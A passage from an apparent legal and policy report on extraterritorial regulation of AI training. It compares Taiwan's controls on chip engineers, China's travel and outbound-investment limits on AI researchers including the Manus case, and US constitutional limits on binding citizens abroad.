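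A residence test would work for a 116-day training run, since engineers posted abroad for that long would probably remain residents. It would fail if the developer moved its staff abroad permanently, because even the citizens among them would no longer be covered. A citizenship test would still cover those citizens unless they gave up their citizenship, which is much harder than giving up residence.

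One advantage of an EU law over a French one is that the sanctions clause covers citizens of all 27 member states, so it would also bind any of the 15 other engineers who were German, Polish or Italian.

France can prosecute its citizens for the most serious crimes wherever they commit them, but for mid-level offenses (*délits*) the Criminal Code normally requires the act to be illegal where it took place. Few host countries would punish someone for skipping an AI test, so a French law that made this a *délit* would have to waive the requirement to cover citizens training AI abroad.

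A British law could avoid much of the problem by copying section 7 of the Bribery Act. The developer would commit an offense if anyone working on its behalf continued the run without the required tests, unless it could prove that its procedures were adequate. It would be liable for what the 15 foreign engineers did, even though they would have no duties of their own.

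## Taiwan's limits on engineers working in mainland China

European and American laws mostly bind people based on citizenship or residence, while Taiwan's also bind people based on what they know. Engineers who have worked on certain government-funded technologies need permission to visit mainland China, and anyone who steals trade secrets about those technologies for use abroad can go to prison for years. Taiwan also prosecutes mainland companies that secretly hire engineers on the island.

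### Why Taiwan controls people

Taiwan makes more than 60 percent of the world's semiconductors and about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, according to *166 Investigations, 36 Convictions* (Edwards, 2026). Part of that lead comes from engineers, who learn over years how to make a manufacturing process work reliably and take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. Taiwanese engineers share a language with mainland employers and live a short flight away, so they are easier to recruit than Dutch or American ones. John Chen, a director of the Taiwanese chip design company MicroIP, said mainland offers were often five times the local salary.

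The Chinese Communist Party's United Front organizations, which build political influence outside the party, also try to identify and win over leading ethnic Chinese chip specialists around the world, with Taiwan as a major target, according to *China's other semiconductor "spy" story* (Feng and Tatlow, 2026).

In February 2021 Hestia Power, a Taiwanese chip design company that a public research institute had helped fund, unexpectedly disbanded. Its key technology and staff moved to a company called Shanghai Hestia Power, according to DIGITIMES. This case in particular pushed several agencies to work on tighter rules, and the legislature amended two laws on May 20, 2022.

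### Who needs permission to travel

The first law, the Cross-Strait Act, governs Taiwan's dealings with mainland China. It requires people who work on core technologies in government-funded research projects to get approval before entering mainland China. The requirement also covers people who did such work within the past three years, according to Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025*. An engineer whose project ended on June 30, 2024, would therefore need approval for any trip to the mainland until mid-2027.

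A committee decides on applications. Its members are officials from the Interior Ministry, the security agencies and the Mainland Affairs Council, which handles relations with China. Anyone who goes to mainland China without approval faces a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million (about $65,000 to $325,000). The rule took effect on April 28, 2023, Taiwan News reported.

The funding condition leaves out many of the most important engineers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's leading contract chipmaker, pays for most of its own research, and an engineer there who has never worked on a government-funded project can fly to Shanghai without asking permission. The rule also doesn't cover a meeting in Singapore with a mainland employer.

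Taiwan's 2022 amendments do not make it a crime to take a job with a mainland chipmaker, whereas the US rule of the same year makes it a crime to service an advanced Chinese chip plant without a license. A Taiwanese engineer may work in Shanghai as long as he gets any required travel approval and does not misuse protected secrets.

### Two crimes and a list of technologies

The second law, the National Security Act, now defines two crimes involving trade secrets about "national core key technologies". The first is economic espionage, which means stealing, copying or leaking such secrets for China, Hong Kong, Macau or a hostile foreign force. The second is infringing such secrets to use them outside Taiwan, even if no hostile power is involved. Organiser's *Taiwan legislators seek to pass bills to protect 'core' tech* (2022) listed the penalties for both shortly before the bill passed.

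| Violation | Prison | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage | 5 to 12 years | NT$5 million to NT$100 million |
| Infringing core secrets for use abroad | 3 to 10 years | NT$5 million to NT$50 million |
| Visiting the mainland without a required approval | None | NT$2 million to NT$10 million |

The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court hears economic espionage cases first, which saves a round of proceedings in an ordinary district court.

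Neither crime could apply until the government had listed the technologies they covered. The National Science and Technology Council issued rules for choosing them in April 2023, according to Chambers' *Investing In... 2026*. An office in the council follows technical developments and proposes entries, and a review committee decides on them. The first list, published in December 2023, had 22 technologies. Taipei Times' *Economic spies may face up to 12 years in prison* reported that they included eight in aerospace, advanced methods of packaging several chips together, and chipmaking processes of 14 nanometers and below. (Smaller numbers are labels for newer generations of chips.) A second batch of ten brought the total to 32.

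### Mainland companies hiring in Taiwan

Mainland companies need government approval to operate in Taiwan. Some hide their identity to hire engineers without it, either by registering through a third country or by putting someone else's name on the documents. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau says that SMIC, China's most advanced contract chipmaker, entered as a Samoan company. The networking company Gongjin Electronics allegedly returned with a Japanese representative after officials rejected its application over suspected military ties.

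The 2022 amendments also punish people who let unapproved mainland companies operate under their names. Offenders face up to three years in prison or a fine of up to NT$15 million, according to Taipei Times (2022).

In 2020, a chip designer in Hsinchu, the center of Taiwan's chip industry, joined Blue Ocean Smart System to design an AI chip for about $120,000 a year. He believed the company was American, but he noticed that he never spoke to an American colleague and that everyone who received his code was in Nanjing. Investigators raided the office in August 2021. Prosecutors later indicted three Taiwanese executives at mainland companies, including one who had registered the Hsinchu business in 2019, Taipei Times (2022) reported. A travel rule would not have stopped the designer, because he could give his work to a mainland company without traveling.

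Taiwan's Investigation Bureau told Rest of World that over six years it completed 166 investigations of technology businesses suspected of hiding ties to China, and another 67 into the theft of trade secrets (*Taiwan's six-year hunt for China's undercover chip labs*, 2026). Rest of World found court records for 36 of the 166 cases, and all 36 had ended in convictions. Taiwan publishes these cases only after judgment, so 36 is a minimum number of convictions and cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

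The raids have continued. In March 2026 investigators questioned 90 people about 11 mainland companies, according to The Manila Times' *Taiwan probes 11 Chinese firms for illegal poaching of tech talent* (2026). Between July 13 and August 4 they searched 64 places, questioned 114 people and investigated 17 companies, including the chip designer Goke Microelectronics and the battery maker CosMX.

In 2024 a Taiwanese court convicted two former Xiaomi executives of running an unauthorized business. Prosecutors said that a Xiaomi co-founder had told the two to set up a phone chip operation, which hired more than two dozen local engineers. Prosecutors also obtained an arrest warrant for Pete Lau, the founder of the phone maker OnePlus, over a software office that had allegedly recruited more than 70 engineers since 2014. Taiwan can punish the local managers of such businesses, but not a founder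 who stays in China.

### The TSMC 2-nanometer case

The best-known prosecution under the new trade-secret crimes involved a Japanese company. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, which sells chipmaking machines to TSMC. From 2023 to 2025 he repeatedly asked TSMC employees for confidential information about its most advanced processes to help his new employer win more orders. The secrets concerned the 2-nanometer and 14-nanometer processes.

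TSMC reported irregularities to the authorities on July 8, 2025. The next month, prosecutors indicted Chen and two TSMC engineers for stealing trade secrets and using core technologies abroad. They sought 14 years in prison for Chen (Taipei Times, 2026). They later charged Tokyo Electron's subsidiary, arguing that it had failed to supervise him.

In April 2026 the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen to ten years. Chen Wei-chieh, another former TSMC employee, received six years, and the engineers Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping received three and two years. The court gave the subsidiary a suspended sentence and ordered it to pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury, a total of about $4.6 million. On July 30 the Supreme Court rejected both Chens' appeals, making their sentences final, according to Taipei Times (2026). An appeal by a Tokyo Electron employee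 convicted of destroying evidence was still pending then.

Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that 2-nanometer technology had reached third parties. The case shows that Taiwan will punish leaks to a company from a friendly country and that TSMC could detect one. It shows less about leaks to the mainland, where a company would have no reason to cooperate with Taiwanese investigators.

A later case may test that. On July 20, 2026, prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager accused of copying 21 confidential documents for China. The case came out of an investigation into an alleged spy network linked to the Chinese military, according to James (2026), *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*.

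### Whether the rules have slowed the flow

There seems to be no published count of the engineers who moved to mainland companies before and after 2022, so any judgment has to rest on weaker evidence. Hui He, who leads research on China's chip industry at the consultancy Omdia, thinks recruitment has slowed in the last three to five years. She credits tighter rules in Taiwan and the United States, as well as China's growing supply of its own engineers. The designer from Blue Ocean turned down another small company because he could not find out enough about it, which suggests the raids have made some engineers more careful.

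The number of raids is a poor guide to how many companies break the law. The bureau raided 100 companies in 2021, its busiest year. By 2025 it was opening about 25 to 30 investigations a year, an investigator told AFP in a report carried by Space Daily. Companies may have stopped breaking the law, become better at hiding, or faced fewer raids. In April 2026, Taiwan's National Security Bureau was still warning that China uses "indirect channels" to recruit engineers and steal technology.

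Prosecutors in Hsinchu have charged nearly 190 people in about 60 cases. They bring charges in roughly 70 percent of their cases about unapproved mainland businesses, but in only about 20 percent of their trade-secret cases. Cheng Lun Huang, a senior prosecutor there, explained that it is usually clear whether a company has approval, while theft of secrets is much harder to prove.

### Objections from both sides

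A commentary in Taipei Times (2022) accepted that the 2022 amendments were necessary for national security but warned that they might restrict people and companies in science and technology. A travel rule burdens an engineer with family or ordinary business on the mainland, even if she doesn't intend to share anything. AFP's *Taiwan tightens laws against China economic espionage* (2022) reported that the Justice Ministry defended the new offenses as a way to protect high-tech industries from "hostile foreign forces and their proxies".

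The Economic Democracy Union, a Taiwanese civic group, said in 2021 that the planned travel rule covered too few people to prevent much theft (Taipei Times, 2021). The funding condition is a compromise between this complaint and the opposite one. People who take public money have some reason to accept limits in return, but that reason has little to do with how dangerous their knowledge is.

The list also raises a constitutional question, because the legislature created serious crimes and left officials to decide what those crimes cover. 趙 (2022), in a Taiwanese military law journal, argued that the law was still precise enough to be constitutional. 趙 also treated a change to the list as a change of fact, not of law. On that view, an engineer who leaked a listed secret could still go to prison after the government removed the technology from the list.

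Engineers at front companies may not know who funds their employer. Vincent Huang, a lawyer who has represented more than a dozen people summoned for questioning, said some of them struggled to prove that they had no way to check. Hui He objects to the whole approach, arguing that Chinese companies hired in Taiwan for ordinary commercial reasons, as Western and Taiwanese companies do on the mainland. Prosecutors would answer that mainland companies can apply for approval, though they may be refused, as Gongjin was.

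### What a law on AI training could use

A US law could copy Taiwan's approach and bind people who have access to a developer's most sensitive training methods, instead of all its American staff. In the example run, the law would exclude an American payroll clerk but cover the 15 foreign engineers who write the core training code. The United States would have a closer link to those engineers than it has now, because they would hold secrets from an American company. That link would still be weaker than nationality, and the host country might not accept it.

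Taiwan's funding condition would be a mistake for AI, because private companies pay for most of the largest training runs. A compute threshold would be a better trigger. It would give engineers a number to check, somewhat like the 14-nanometer entry on Taiwan's list. A list of secret training methods would be harder to write, and each entry would go out of date as soon as someone published the method.

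The trade-secret crimes would not cover the example run. They protect the owner of a secret from people who take it without permission, but the Delaware developer owns its methods and has chosen to use them abroad. A training law would have to require the government's permission as well as the owner's. The trade-secret crimes could still apply to an engineer who copied the developer's code and started an untested run for someone else.

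A travel rule, like the one mainland China applies to some of its AI researchers, would give officials advance notice that a developer was sending staff abroad. It would not affect the six managers, who can approve every stage from California, or engineers who work remotely. Taiwan's three-year period would be more useful because, if it applied to any work on large training runs anywhere, it would also cover people who left the developer to join a foreign competitor.

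Taiwan's prosecutors succeed most often when they only need to show that a permit is missing. A training law could likewise make it an offense to start a large run, or continue to the next stage, without a permit. Investigators would have to prove that the run took place and that no permit existed, which is easier than proving that a safety test was inadequate. Front companies would remain a problem, because a developer could rent computers through a business with no visible connection to it.

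## China's limits on travel and overseas work by AI researchers

Mainland China also tries to keep technical knowledge at home by controlling the people who have it, but its practice is less open than Taiwan's. According to press reports, some leading AI researchers at private companies need official permission to go abroad. Beijing does not appear to have published any rule that names these people or explains how they can apply. In 2026 it published two related sets of regulations, one on sending technical staff overseas and one on barring people from leaving the country, but neither deals with the safety of AI models.

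### What officials have reportedly told AI staff

Reports of travel limits on Chinese AI researchers and executives first appeared in early 2025, soon after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed less computing than many experts had expected. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had warned the country's leading AI entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, Beijing feared that researchers would leak technical information, that American companies would acquire valuable technology, or that the United States would detain executives as bargaining chips. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* also cites a fear that foreign companies would hire researchers away. In the same period, The Information reported that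 some DeepSeek staff had to hand over their passports.

On May 26, 2026, Bloomberg reported that founders, researchers and executives doing advanced AI work at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval before any trip abroad. China has long held the passports of academics, public employees and managers of state-owned companies (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*), but extending travel controls to private companies was new. It was unclear whether the limits depended on seniority or role.

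According to a summary by the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), Bloomberg reported in late September that officials had told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. Bloomberg's sources expected the list of people needing approval to grow.

| Date | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Advice to AI leaders to avoid the United States | Press reports |
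| Early 2025 | Some DeepSeek staff hand over passports | Press reports |
| May 2026 | Approval for top staff at private AI companies | Bloomberg, citing unnamed people |
| July 1, 2026 | Limits on sending technical staff abroad | Published regulation |
| September 15, 2026 | Exit bans for breaking technology-export rules | Published regulation |
| September 2026 | Approval for some executives' families | Bloomberg, citing unnamed people |

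Reports of the unpublished measures are plausible because several news organizations have described a consistent pattern over 18 months. But those organizations may have relied on some of the same sources, and outsiders can't check how many researchers the limits cover or how often officials refuse a trip. The Next Web found it hard to tell company policy from government guidance, since researchers often hand over their passports to their employer.

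### The legal basis for an exit ban

The main statute is the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since July 2013. Article 12 lets departments of the State Council, China's cabinet, stop a citizen from leaving if they decide the person may endanger national security or interests. They do not have to show that the person has committed an offense.

A separate law requires people whose jobs give them access to state secrets to get approval before going abroad. This would cover a researcher on a military project. It is a weaker basis for restricting someone who builds a commercial chatbot, because the law does not protect ordinary business secrets, which are also part of the reported justification for the limits.

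In July 2026 the State Council added a regulation on exit and entry, known as Order 841, which took effect on September 15. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), a translation, shows that Article 4 allows exit bans in three situations:

- A citizen has served administrative detention for crossing the border illegally or obtaining travel documents by fraud. The ban lasts from six months to three years.
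- A citizen has broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests. The ban lasts from six months to three years after the person returns to China.
- A citizen has violated export-control or technology-export rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The regulation sets no time limit for this ban.

Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. They can skip this if notice might affect national security or a criminal investigation, and AI cases could easily fall under that exception.

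The regulation is narrower than some press accounts suggested. Article 4 names no industry and requires a violation, but Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, described the regulation as aimed specifically at people working in batteries, rare earths and AI. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, conclude that authorities may not bar someone from leaving solely because of their job or employer, and that the regulation creates no general system of exit approvals. If Bloomberg's reports are accurate, officials are going further than the regulation does.

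Song and Guan also distinguish between an employer holding an employee's travel documents and a formal exit ban, which border officers enforce. The difference may matter little to a DeepSeek engineer whose company holds their passport.

Beijing describes the exit-entry regulation mainly as a service to travelers. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) quotes a police university professor on its travel warnings and clearer routes to remedies. The State Council's stated purpose also includes protecting national security and development interests. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that officials can define the offenses vaguely and adjust them easily, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). He thought only actual cases would show outsiders how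 Beijing uses the power. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that tracks these rules, had found no reported use of the technology ban by November 6.

### How Beijing undid the sale of Manus

The clearest case of China using an exit ban against an AI company predates the new regulation. Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports, began in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Prior writes that it moved partly to avoid the US investment restrictions, which had already led the Treasury to examine Benchmark Capital's stake.

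Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion, and Chinese authorities began investigating the deal soon afterward. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports Meta's statement that the deal "complied fully with applicable law". In April 2026 the authorities ordered Meta, on national security grounds, to undo the purchase. They also reportedly barred Manus's two founders, both Chinese nationals, from leaving the country.

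Meta complied, and from the beginning of June it shut Manus and its staff out of Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that the founders were looking for $1 billion to help buy the company back. Early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, joined the plan. Manus also considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August, Manus told users that it would delete data that some of them had generated since the day of the sale.

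The travel ban seems to have ended after Manus began separating from Meta. In mid-August the Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that Beijing planned to lift the ban and that the chief executive, Xiao Hong, had told staff he would soon return to Singapore (now Finance's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*). Regulators had reportedly assured Manus that they would not interfere with its operations after the split. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that the company was independent again by early September, under its original founders. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026), published in Singapore on October 8, reported that Manus had raised more than $500 million and that Xiao was free to travel.

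Neither the seller nor the buyer was a Chinese company at the time of the sale. Manus was a national of Singapore under the incorporation test that European governments defended in the pipeline dispute. Its nationality did not protect it, because its founders were still Chinese citizens and in China when Beijing decided to act. Chinese border officers could not have held them if they had stayed in Singapore.

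The exit ban's contribution is harder to judge. Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, and that alone may have been enough to make it give way. The timing suggests Beijing used the ban as leverage, though it may also have wanted the founders available for questioning.

The order also came late. Meta had owned Manus for about five months before it cut off access, and unwinding the deal could not erase what Meta's engineers had already learned. A government that tried to stop an offshore training run by pressuring the developer's founders could also act too late, since the example run would finish in 116 days.

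The Next Web reports that several other Chinese start-ups, including Moonshot AI, considered moving their legal home back to mainland China, partly because Beijing had signaled that companies incorporated offshore would find it harder to list their shares there. In late April, officials also told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to refuse American capital unless they had clearance.

### The outbound investment rules of July 2026

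On June 1, 2026, the State Council published its first comprehensive regulation on outbound investment, Order 837, which took effect a month later. According to the text in Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026), it applies to investors "within the territory" of China, meaning companies, other organizations and resident individuals. The law firm Charltons, in *China's 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026), reads this as including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies. A Chinese citizen who has settled in Singapore would probably not count as an investor, so the regulation's reach depends more on residence than on nationality.

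Article 13 matters most for engineers. It bars investors carrying out projects abroad from transferring technology whose export China prohibits, and requires them to get permission to transfer technology whose export China restricts. It specifically covers transfers made by sending technical staff abroad, organizing people to work there, giving technical guidance across borders, or arranging training.

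Earlier rules focused on formal transfers, such as licenses and the delivery of source code. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, those rules did not clearly cover the posting of engineers, foreign teams' access to development systems in China, or the relocation of a research project. Article 13 now clearly covers staff postings and other arrangements that transfer the technology in substance.

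China has no general ban on overseas work by AI researchers. A Chinese developer may send engineers to a foreign data center without an export license if they take no technology listed in China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies. Since 2020 the catalogue has included some AI entries, such as speech interfaces and algorithms that recommend content. Methods for training a large language model might fall under such an entry depending on the details, so officials have room to decide either way.

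Article 15 allows security reviews of outbound investments and of later sales of the foreign assets. Morrison Foerster notes that the review may cover deals entirely outside China, wherever the companies are registered, and warns that officials might apply it to deals already closed. This would give Beijing a written basis for an order like the one against Meta. The firm calls the practice at issue "offshore washing", in which a company with Chinese roots reorganizes abroad to shed its ties to China.

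The fines are small, at 0.1 to 1 percent of the investment, with personal fines of up to RMB 100,000 (about $14,800) for the managers responsible. If a Chinese developer invested $557 million, the estimated computing cost of the example run, the maximum fine on the company would be about $5.6 million. A developer would worry far more that officials can also order it to stop the project and sell its foreign assets, and ban it from investing abroad for up to three years.

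### Engineers at data centers in Southeast Asia

Some Chinese developers send staff abroad to train models. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held data for training a model on rented servers with Nvidia chips.

If those engineers needed exit approval, officials could stop the trip or ask what the model was for. Article 13 might not apply to them. Renting servers for a few months gives a developer no ownership or control of the data center, so it may not count as an investment, although the regulation's definition also includes "other related rights and interests". And the engineers would be using their employer's technology themselves, without handing it to anyone in Malaysia.

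Engineers in Beijing can also avoid travel by uploading the data and running the training job remotely, which leaves border officers nothing to inspect. The Chinese government has little reason to discourage either travel or remote training as long as the developer brings the finished model back to China.

### Effects on recruitment and research

Nobody appears to have published a count of canceled trips, refused approvals or researchers who left China because of the limits. The Next Web cites an 89 percent fall in the migration of AI talent to the United States since 2017. Most of that period came before the first reported travel limits, and the figure is not specific to Chinese researchers, so it is almost useless for judging the limits' effect.

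Several analysts expect the limits to backfire. Bloomberg suggested they may force researchers with global ambitions to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. Students who expect to lose their passports once they become important have a reason to leave before then. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis quoted by Prior, thinks limits on skilled workers will do more damage than limits on money, partly because some engineers will turn down foreign postings for fear of an indefinite ban. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent (quoted in Nusca).

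Researchers now working abroad face a similar choice about returning to China, which has attracted some of them with money and large teams. Song-Chun Zhu, for instance, left the University of California, Los Angeles in 2020 to lead a well-funded AI institute in Beijing. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' essay *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, by the Oxford researcher Alexander Yen, warns that anyone who follows him may lose the freedom to leave. It describes the movement as one-sided because Western researchers can go to China, while China can keep its own researchers at home.

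The limits also make joint research harder, since conferences, visits and shared projects all involve travel. Beijing may still consider them worthwhile. *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026) describes a company that failed to expand beyond China but raised plenty of money when it returned. Investors were not deterred, but one well-known start-up is not enough evidence to judge how the limits affect the supply of engineers over several years.

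### Stopping people at the border or punishing them later

An exit ban works before any violation occurs. Officials impose it entirely on their own territory, without evidence from a foreign data center or help from a foreign court. Most laws on conduct abroad rely instead on the threat of punishment. The government waits for a violation, gathers evidence and prosecutes if the person comes within reach, which can take many years, as it did with the nuclear engineer Allen Ho.

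Travel limits restrict people who have done nothing wrong. To stop one engineer from sharing secrets, officials may have to hold back hundreds who only want to attend a conference or see relatives. A prosecutor has to persuade a court that somebody broke a law, but no court is involved when an employer holds someone's passport.

Exit controls also stop working once a person has left. Suppose the developer in the example run were Chinese, with 22 Chinese engineers at the site and six managers in Beijing. Officials could refuse to let the engineers leave, or let them leave only after the developer promised to test the model between stages. If the developer broke that promise in the eighth week, the border police could do nothing about the engineers already at the site. Exit controls would not affect the managers either, because they could approve the next stage from Beijing.

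The reported approvals for families may make up for some of this. An engineer whose husband and children can't join her abroad has a strong reason to come home, and perhaps to follow instructions while she is away. Under Order 841, she could also face an exit ban after returning if she broke the law abroad, though that prospect could persuade her never to return.

A democratic government would find much of this hard to copy, and in the United States the constitutional right to travel would be an obstacle. A narrower version would require a developer to report which staff it sends to a large offshore training run, without letting officials block anyone's trip. The report would identify the people who could later be questioned or charged, but it would not cover a run the developer managed entirely from home.

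## US constitutional limits on regulating citizens abroad

The Constitution would prevent US officials from copying much of what China reportedly does to its AI researchers, but it is less of an obstacle to requirements on training itself. Congress can probably require American developers and engineers to test their models abroad if it writes the law clearly. A president acting without Congress would have weaker legal authority. A ban on advising foreign colleagues could violate free speech rights.

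A court would first ask whether Congress had the power to pass the law, then whether the text applied abroad, and finally whether the law violated anyone's rights.

### Congress's power over citizens abroad

Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive, was living in Paris when US prosecutors wanted him as a witness in a trial that grew out of the Teapot Dome bribery scandal. A US consul served him with subpoenas under a 1926 law that let American courts summon citizens from abroad. Blackmer stayed in Paris, so a court fined him $60,000, to be collected from his property in the United States. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fines in *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), reasoning that a citizen who lives abroad still owes allegiance to the United States and must obey the laws it applies to him. The government could use the same method against an engineer who had moved abroad but still owned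 property in the United States.

Dual citizens have the same duties as other US citizens. Tomoya Kawakita, a dual American and Japanese citizen, was convicted of treason for his treatment of American prisoners of war at a Japanese mine. He argued that he had given up his American citizenship in 1943, according to Oxford University Press' *Kawakita v. United States*, but the Supreme Court upheld the conviction 4–3. An engineer with American and host-country citizenship would therefore be bound by a US law on AI training unless she had actually lost her American citizenship.

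Individual states also have some of this power. In *Skiriotes v. Florida* (1941), a sponge diver challenged Florida's ban on using diving equipment in the Gulf of Mexico. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may govern its citizens on the high seas if it has a legitimate interest and Congress has not passed a conflicting law. California might try to rely on this ruling to regulate a developer's foreign training runs. But courts also strike down state laws that interfere with national foreign policy, as the Supreme Court did in 2000 with Massachusetts' restrictions on companies doing business in Burma.

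Federal laws must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress. For AI training, the obvious one is the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations. Courts disagree about how much activity abroad this power covers, and most of the disputes concern the PROTECT Act's ban on sexual abuse of children by Americans overseas. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the West Coast, upheld the conviction of a man who had paid for sex with boys in Cambodia. In 2015 another appeals court upheld the prosecution of a clergyman for non-commercial abuse in Haiti. But in 2022 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and nearby states, held that the foreign commerce power did not cover non-commercial abuse by an American teacher in Cambodia. It upheld his conviction anyway, because Congress had passed the law partly to carry out a treaty.

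Justice Clarence Thomas wanted the Supreme Court to take up the question in 2017, warning that some lower courts' reasoning would let Congress regulate economic activity anywhere in the world. Even a fairly narrow reading of Congress's power would probably cover the example run, because the developer sends money and code across the US border to lease computers and build a commercial product. An American professor who trained a large model without pay on a foreign university's computers would have a stronger objection. A treaty on AI training would help answer that objection, as the treaty on child exploitation did in the Sixth Circuit.

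### Wording that applies abroad

Although Congress can regulate citizens abroad, courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. Ali Boureslan, an American citizen, sued the oil company Aramco under Title VII after it fired him in Saudi Arabia. In 1991 the Supreme Court ruled against him because the statute's general references to commerce did not show that Congress meant it to apply overseas. Congress amended Title VII later that year to cover American citizens working abroad.

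The Supreme Court has since developed a two-step test. A court first asks whether Congress clearly made a provision apply abroad. If not, it identifies the conduct the provision is mainly about and asks whether that conduct took place in the United States. The Supreme Court applied this test to securities fraud in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), to organized crime in *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), and to trademarks in *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023).

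The Australian bank case shows how demanding the second step can be. Foreign investors who had bought the bank's shares in Australia alleged that some of the deception took place in Florida. They lost because the law was about buying and selling securities, and their purchases had happened abroad.

Suppose Congress banned training above 10^26 operations without safety tests but did not mention foreign countries. The developer in the example run would argue that the ban is about training, all of which takes place abroad. The government could reply that the ban is about the decision to train, which the six managers make in California. Congress should not rely on that argument, since the developer could move the managers abroad.

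The statute should therefore apply expressly to US persons "wherever located", as the export statute does. It should also name controlled foreign subsidiaries if Congress wants to bind them directly. Each part of the law should state whether it applies abroad. In RJR Nabisco, the Supreme Court held that some of the federal racketeering statute's criminal provisions applied abroad, but that private plaintiffs still had to show an injury within the United States.

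An older exception covers crimes against the government itself. In 1922 the U.S. Supreme Court considered a plot to defraud a government-owned shipping company, carried out partly on the high seas and partly in Brazil. The Court treated the statute's reach as a matter of interpretation and let the case proceed, although Congress had not mentioned conduct abroad. On this reasoning, existing law might cover an engineer who sent a US agency a false safety report from the host country, but it would not cover one who only skipped a test.

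### What a president could do without a new law

A president who did not want to wait for Congress would most likely rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). It is broader than the export statute and lets the president regulate or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

The developer's lease with the local data center owner would qualify. The subsidiary's property probably would too, because the subsidiary is a foreign company. A president could ban payments on such leases without a license and grant licenses only to developers that agreed to safety tests.

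In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided 6–3 on February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA by holding that the act does not authorize tariffs. The majority reasoned that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. It also described the act's nine verbs, which include "prohibit" and "compel", as tools for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". A ban on an American company's foreign lease fits that description quite well.

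Part of the opinion is less helpful to a president. Chief Justice Roberts and two other justices relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the government needs clear authorization from Congress to exercise an unusually important power. They rejected an exception for emergencies and noted that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in the statute's half century. A developer challenging an order that supervised AI research would likewise argue that no president had used IEEPA for that purpose.

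Only three justices joined that part. Three others reached the same result from the statute's ordinary meaning, and the three dissenters would have upheld the tariffs. Roberts also left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that affect foreign affairs. The ruling is therefore a stronger argument against an order covering every large American training run than against one restricting leases in particular countries.

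The bigger problem remains that the president would have to find a foreign threat in an American company's own model. A president could cite the risk that the host government or foreign spies would seize the model. Courts rarely question such findings, and in the tariff case the government argued that courts could not review them at all.

IEEPA also bars the president from directly or indirectly regulating exports of "information or informational materials". The act's examples include publications, films and news feeds. In 2020 two federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, relying partly on this exemption because the app carried its users' videos and other expression.

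The government reads the exemption narrowly. Furman's *Rona v. Trump* (2025), an opinion by a federal judge in New York, describes the government's argument that the exemption covers widely circulated materials in a standard format but not "bespoke" ones, such as interactive training. On that reading, a president could not use IEEPA to stop a developer from publishing a research paper, and perhaps not from posting a finished model for anyone to download, but could still restrict private advice or code written for one foreign team. The exemption limits only IEEPA, so Congress could go further in a new statute, subject to the First Amendment.

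### Whether training a model is speech

Courts review laws that restrict speech at two main levels. They usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that depends on what people say. The government must then prove that the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass this test. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to a law that restricts speech only incidentally, which means the law must serve an important interest and not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

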